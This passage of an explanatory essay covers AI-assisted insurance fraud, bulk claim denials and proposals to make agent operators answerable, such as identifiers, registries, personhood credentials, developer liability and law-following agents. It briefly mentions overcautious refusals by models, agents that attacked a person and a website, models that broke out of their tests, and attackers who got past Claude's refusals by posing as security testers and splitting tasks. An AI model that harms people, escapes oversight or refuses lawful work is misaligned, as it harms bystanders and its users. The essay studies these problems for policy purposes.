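British insurers saw fewer claims and a higher average value. If a few operators were using AI to claim in bulk, one would expect many more claims and a lower average, since small claims attract less scrutiny. The most common fraud was exaggerating a loss, with 26,900 cases. Aviva (excluding Direct Line) says that motor fraudsters are moving from staged collisions towards inflated bills for repairs, hire cars and injuries. In an Admiral survey, 13% of people admitted inflating a claim.

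There is also evidence of organised fraud. Staged or invented incidents rose by 30% across the industry but still made up only about 5,600 cases, or 6% of the total. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) reports a surge in staged crashes at Allianz. Aviva also describes a small number of dishonest loss assessors, who handle claims on customers' behalf and inflate the costs. An insurer might record 50 exaggerating customers when one assessor inflated all 50 claims.

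Travel insurance fits the pattern of mass claiming better. Detected cases rose by 85% to 4,500, while their value rose by only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average fell by more than a third to about £1,900. Many travellers may have discovered they could edit a receipt, a few people may have filed a lot of claims, or insurers may have begun checking smaller ones. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations because they count claims rather than claimants.

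The evidence suggests that many customers exaggerate their claims and that organised groups account for a smaller share of the fraud. This makes the problem harder to fix by removing a few offenders. *The changing face of insurance fraudsters* (Worsfold, 2026) discusses how insurers also struggle to distinguish deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship.

People who exaggerate a real loss risk getting nothing, because an insurer that discovers the lie may reject the whole claim. A customer who adds £500 to a real loss of £5,000 therefore risks £5,000 to gain £500. Someone who invents the entire loss under a false name has no genuine claim to lose.

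### Altered photographs

AI has made it easier to exaggerate a claim. Admiral's examples include a designer watch that an AI filter made to look damaged, and a damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. Most of the altered images Admiral sees are amateurish, but AI is making them more realistic. Aviva is seeing more AI-generated images and altered documents, particularly in motor claims. Neither company says how many of its suspect claims involved AI.

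Younger customers may be more willing to alter evidence for a claim. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, 55% of Generation Z and 49% of millennials said they would be somewhat or very likely to slightly alter a photo or document for a claim, compared with 12% of baby boomers. Verisk sells fraud-detection services to insurers, and people who say they might edit a photo may not do it.

A case at Allianz is more worrying because the method could be repeated many times. Someone copied a picture of a van from a business's social media page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened (Rosanes, in *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*). A customer who edits a photo of their own watch can do so only a few times before the insurer notices, but a person who claims that an insured driver hit their van needs neither a policy nor a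 van, and social media offers a vast supply of pictures. A fleet of AI agents could find pictures of suitable vehicles, add the damage and write the repair invoices. It would still need somewhere to receive the money, and the supposed other driver might deny that the accident happened.

### Databases, image checks and visits

Insurers can share claims records to catch a customer who asks two companies to pay for the same watch. In Britain they can also put a proven fraudster on the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it extremely difficult for that person to buy insurance from anyone. Such databases work well against people who use their own names, but investigators need to match bank accounts, devices and email addresses when the identities are stolen. The IRS knew about Rufai's email address, but that did not stop Washington State from paying claims filed with it. Matching also produces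 false positives, since relatives share bank accounts and hundreds of unrelated people may live in one apartment building.

In *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), the law firm Debevoise suggests several ways to check photographs. An insurer can ask for pictures from several angles with an object that shows scale, ask for the original files, or run software that detects AI images. An adjuster can also visit in person or inspect the damage by live video, telling the customer where to point the camera. The firm warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or refusing genuine claims.

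When most claims are honest, software that detects faked images can easily flag more genuine claims than fakes. British consumers made 900,000 home insurance claims in 2024, a witness told a UK Parliament committee. If 2% contained a faked image, and the software caught 90% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine claims, it would flag 16,200 fakes and 17,640 genuine claims. The real error rates could be better or worse. Many phones now use AI to sharpen ordinary photos, which may confuse a detector.

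A visit settles most of these doubts, because an adjuster can check whether the bumper in a picture is really cracked. If each visit took two hours including travel, visiting all 900,000 homes would occupy about 1,000 full-time adjusters, while visiting only the 33,840 flagged homes would occupy fewer than 40. Insurers can therefore inspect before they refuse a claim, as long as flags stay rare. If an operator files thousands of convincing false claims, insurers have to make more visits and honest customers wait longer.

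A British customer whose insurer refuses a claim can complain to the insurer and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In one case, Admiral refused a motor claim that it considered fraudulent, then reviewed the whole claim again after the customer complained. An ombudsman investigator reviewed the events and agreed with the refusal, but noted that Admiral could have kept him better informed. She thought its offer of £150 was fair compensation. No one could give the 17,640 people in the illustration such careful treatment within a few weeks.

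### Denials in bulk

An insurer can also use automation to refuse claims faster than customers can challenge them. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had a system that checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If there was no match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal records, the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. They refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

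At that speed, all 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours. Appealing them all would have taken patients 300,000 hours, even at one hour per appeal. Most people do not appeal. For one of the tests, Cigna reportedly expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with federal marketplace insurance appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the refusals they appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so probably fewer than 44% of all refusals were wrong, but the share could still be large.

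Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology rather than AI, helped it pay doctors faster, and did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay for a test they have already had.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 and asked to represent others in the same position. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Unlike the fraudsters who targeted Washington, Cigna is easy to find and can pay a judgment. It also allegedly treated everyone the same way, as a class action requires. The court could examine the 1.2-second review once instead of 300,000 times, although it might still have to consider patients individually to decide which treatments Cigna should have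 covered.

Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, so an insurer cannot leave that decision to software alone. The rule alone would not have prevented what the reporters described, because a doctor had signed every one of Cigna's refusals. A minimum review time or regular audits of randomly selected refusals would more directly address how quickly doctors signed them. AI could also make appeals easier by drafting them for patients, and if 50% appealed instead of 5%, refusing in bulk would save the insurer much less.

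## Proposals to make someone answerable for each agent

Unlike Cigna's patients, who knew whom to sue, Scott Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent that attacked him. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to make somebody answerable for what agents do. Online services could demand identification from agents, or proof that each account belongs to a different person. Courts could make AI companies pay for the harm agents cause. Developers could build agents that refuse unlawful orders, which would help even when nobody can find the operator.

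### An identifier for each agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the AI system for users). In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) described what an identifier might contain. Each would have a unique code for a single instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, because two copies of the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions or if someone has hijacked one of them. The identifier could also include the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the codes of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

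Chan and colleagues use scam calls as an example:

1. A user starts an agent, which creates sub-agents through several AI companies and tells each one to make scam calls.
2. Each sub-agent gives its identifier to the phone service, which stores it with the record of the call.
3. Victims complain, and the phone service passes the records to the police.
4. The police go to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links between sub-agents back to the first agent and its user.

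They concede that police could often do the same thing by tracing internet addresses, so in this case identifiers might only save time. To keep scammers from copying other people's identifiers, the AI company would have to sign each one digitally, as a domain signs an email. Even then, a thief might steal one, and the police could accuse an innocent user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

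An identifier also helps only if the agent presents it. About 700 agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and an agent would be unlikely to show an identifier to a system it was breaking into. Identifiers are more useful where a service can refuse to act without one, so Chan and colleagues would start with large financial transactions and services that contact people. They recommend limited experiments, in which services might slow down agents without identifiers but still let them in.

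Most of this infrastructure does not exist yet. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which cites the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the gap to a society without birth records or driving licences. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether agent identities would work at scale. Some private standards cover parts of the problem. In October 2025 Visa introduced a protocol that lets approved shopping agents sign their requests to online shops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires logging of what agents do. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk AI systems in a public database, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an entry records only the system and its provider. A victim could not use it to find out who was running a particular agent.

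### The AI AGENT Act

The United States has no general registry of agents, but a Senate bill would create a registry for those that act on consumers' behalf. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026, and it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that online platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to let in the agents their users choose, but an agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC.

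The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office, would let platforms refuse agents that come from unregistered providers or repeatedly facilitate fraud. It would also let platforms charge for unusually heavy use. People who run their own agents would count as providers and have to register too. CyberScoop reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

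The bill's main purpose is to stop large platforms from shutting out rival companies' agents, which gives honest providers a reason to register. The bill offers much less to a stranger whom an agent harms. The draft requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but the person who gets access to them is the agent's user. It lets users, platforms and agents complain to the FTC but does not mention bystanders. Someone in Shambaugh's position would probably still need a court order to get the operator's name. An offender could also use an agent that operates a person's web browser and looks to the platform like that person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address these agents.

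Registration could also threaten anonymous speech. If every agent can be traced to a name, a government or an angry company could use the registry to unmask a critic who used an agent to publish. The usual reply is that other people would see only a code, the AI company would keep the name, and linking the two would require a court order. That would protect the critic from the angry company but do little against a government that can order the AI company to hand over names, a risk Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

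Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go further and propose registering a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate. A victim would then have a named defendant with property to seize. But owners could leave an A-corp with almost no assets, as robocallers do with their companies, unless the law required it to hold assets or insurance. The certificate rule also wouldn't deter a thief who takes payment in Bitcoin, because the thief doesn't need the law to recognise the transaction.

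### A registry that covers 90% of agents

Suppose there are a million agents, offenders run 10,000 of them, and a registry reliably identifies the operators of 90% of all agents. The registry's value depends on how many of the offenders' agents are in it.

| | Offenders spread evenly | All offenders unregistered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offending agents among the 900,000 registered | 9,000 | 0 |
| Offending agents among the 100,000 unregistered | 1,000 | 10,000 |
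| Share of offending agents the registry can trace | 90% | 0% |
| Lawful agents turned away for each offender, if services refuse all unregistered agents | 99 | 9 |

The registry can trace nine in ten offenders if they are spread evenly among registered and unregistered agents, but none if they all stay unregistered, even though its coverage is the same. It can still narrow the search in that case, because one in ten unregistered agents would then be an offender, compared with one in a hundred agents overall. But a service that refused every unregistered agent would turn away 90,000 lawful ones to stop 10,000 offenders.

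A service could instead limit how many messages each unregistered agent sends. If 10,000 offending agents each send 1,000 messages a day, a daily limit of ten per agent would cut the total from 10 million to 100,000, and many lawful agents would never reach the limit. The operators could get around this by running 100 times as many agents, unless something made each additional agent expensive.

Deliberate offenders have the strongest reasons to avoid identifiers. They can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no AI company attaches one. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would issue identifiers to people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. Honest hobbyists might well use it, but a fraudster would not, or would register under a stolen name. False filings in the FCC's database of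 phone companies show that registration under stolen names is a real problem.

Careless operators are more likely than fraudsters to be in the registry. The person who says he set up MJ Rathbun to fix scientific software had no obvious reason to avoid registration, and he might have registered if the agent's software had done it automatically. A registry is therefore likely to help more with harm that operators didn't intend than with fraud.

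### One person, one credential

A personhood credential shows a website that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account there, without revealing who the person is. It is meant to make the number of accounts match the number of people more closely again. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues named the idea in 2024, though cryptographers had worked on similar systems for years. As Chan and colleagues note, the credential identifies a unique human, not an AI system.

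One version works like this:

1. A person proves to an issuer, such as a passport office, that they are real and have not enrolled before.
2. Their phone creates a long random number, the secret, and keeps it. It sends the issuer a scrambled version that does not reveal the secret, and the issuer adds this to a public list.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone puts the secret and the website's name through a one-way calculation, which is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The result is the person's pseudonym on that site.
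4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a proof that it came from one of the secrets behind the public list, without showing which one.
5. The website checks the proof and looks for an existing account with that pseudonym.

In symbols, pseudonym = H(secret, website), where H is the one-way calculation. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so someone the site has banned cannot rejoin with the same credential. Their pseudonym on another site looks completely different, so the two sites cannot use it to work out that they share a user.

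The proof in step 4 is called a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you say whether they were swapped. If you were only guessing, you would get 20 rounds in a row right about once in a million attempts. Your friend becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns which ball is which colour. The phone similarly proves to the website that its owner is on the list without revealing the owner's place on it.

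A platform could use the credential to make its strikes effective, since a banned scammer could no longer buy a new account for a dollar. It could also limit each person to one open appeal, which would stop a fleet of agents from filing a hundred thousand. But the credential would not help a victim identify the offender. If someone posts a libel under a pseudonym, the website can ban the author permanently and still have no name to give a court.

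### People without documents and credentials for rent

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. If websites required a credential that only passport offices could issue, those people would lose access to much of the internet. A government could also refuse credentials to its opponents. Supporters reply that there should be several issuers, some of which could verify people by a body scan or by the word of people who already have credentials. Each extra issuer weakens the limit on accounts per person, because someone who enrols with five issuers could open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. That would still severely restrict someone who wants 10,000 accounts.

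That person would probably try to rent credentials. In the earlier illustration, a scammer earned $4 from each account before a three-strike rule closed it. If people charged $5 to lend their credentials, the scammer would lose a dollar on every account. But a romance scam that averaged $10 per account would still be profitable. North Korea's workers and the typists who filed false benefit claims suggest that an operator could recruit people for this work. However, 10,000 accounts would now require 10,000 willing people, any of whom might report the scheme, and lenders could lose their own access to the site.

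Thieves could also enrol in other people's names. A credential on a worker's own phone might have stopped the criminals who claimed benefits in Washington State with stolen personal details, but only if the issuer had asked for better evidence of identity than the state did.

The best-known working system is World, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before, and more than 10 million people had signed up by mid-2025. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans, which illustrates how much trust an issuer needs even if websites learn nothing about its users. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet will support pseudonyms, but the law does not require platforms to limit each person to one account.

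### Making AI companies pay

Making AI companies liable would give victims the solvent defendant that Shavell recommended, and would give that defendant a reason to prevent harm. Suppose an agent does $1,000 of damage to a stranger once in every 100,000 tasks. Someone who runs it for 50 tasks will almost certainly never see the problem. A developer whose agents complete a billion tasks a year would owe $10 million a year, so any complete fix that cost less than that would save it money.

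The SAFE AI Act would apply this idea to the most advanced models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Jacobs's office describes the proposal as a minimum standard that states could build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). A different draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws.

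The rule seems to fit Hugging Face's case well, and perhaps Shambaugh's, but it works poorly for deliberate fraud, because an agent that cheats people on its operator's orders is doing what the operator intended. Lawyers would also argue over whose intention counts, since a developer never intends its models to help with fraud.

A victim would still have to show whose model caused the harm, and then, under most existing law, that the company was at fault, which Mark Walters could not do against OpenAI. There are several proposals to ease that burden:

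- The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.
- Another Future of Life Institute bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer of a product. Courts would look at its testing, its security and the means of human control, and distributors and deployers could share the liability.
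- Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would let a jury hear a negligence case without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort.

Because of its threshold, the strict liability bill would do little about the typical harm from a fleet, which is a small loss to each of many people. Ramakrishnan's rule has no threshold, but few people would sue over $50, so victims would need a class action.

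Developers can reasonably object that they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general tool. If they have to pay for every misuse, they may make their models refuse lawful requests that look risky, as ChatGPT refused to discuss anyone called Brian Hood. Limiting developers' liability to the model's unintended actions partly answers this objection, because the operator is then liable for deliberate misuse, but developers still have an incentive to make their models refuse too much.

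Companies abroad that release downloadable models may be beyond an American court's reach, and small developers may have no money to pay damages. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers a no-fault compensation scheme, which could pay victims without deciding who was to blame. That would help when nobody can trace the agent. But the scheme would have to check claims itself, and paying for harm by unknown agents would make it an obvious target for fraud.

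Some liability law is already in force. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so most victims of fraud and libel will have to rely on other laws.

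### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Lawsuits come after the harm, whereas *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent it by having developers build agents that obey their users only within the law. The paper contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user. A henchman may behave well most of the time, like the paper's drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit, but it will commit a crime that is profitable and hard to detect.

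O'Keefe and colleagues propose putting legal duties on AI agents as well as on people. Agents would become "legal actors" but would have no rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally cannot call an AI's action illegal at present, because AI systems have no legal status. In sensitive settings, especially government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Elsewhere, fines and lawsuits could discourage people from making or using agents that would break the law to serve their users.

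A developer can copy a law-following model as often as it likes, which a police force cannot do with its officers. Because each agent would check its own conduct, enforcement capacity would grow with the number of agents, and victims would not have to do anything. An operator who never reads what an agent publishes would have some protection against the agent's worst ideas.

People disagree about what the law requires, however, and an agent may have to decide in seconds what a court would consider for months. The same accusation may be lawful opinion in one country and libel in another. An agent that refuses whenever it has doubts would suppress much honest criticism. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that agents should be free to take some legal risks, and that obeying basic criminal, constitutional and tort law matters most. That would cover extortion and computer break-ins, which are usually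 clearly illegal. They leave open which other laws agents should have to obey.

Operators can also lie to an agent. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences, and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. An operator can instead download a model and train it not to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems, but a small fleet of agents may not need such a system.

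AI companies already tell their agents to follow the law, although no American statute requires agents to do so. The models that broke out of their tests in July and August 2026 show that developers cannot yet guarantee obedience. Even a perfectly obedient agent may not see that it is part of an offence, since each of the dating company's personas, for example, could treat its own conversation as harmless flirting.
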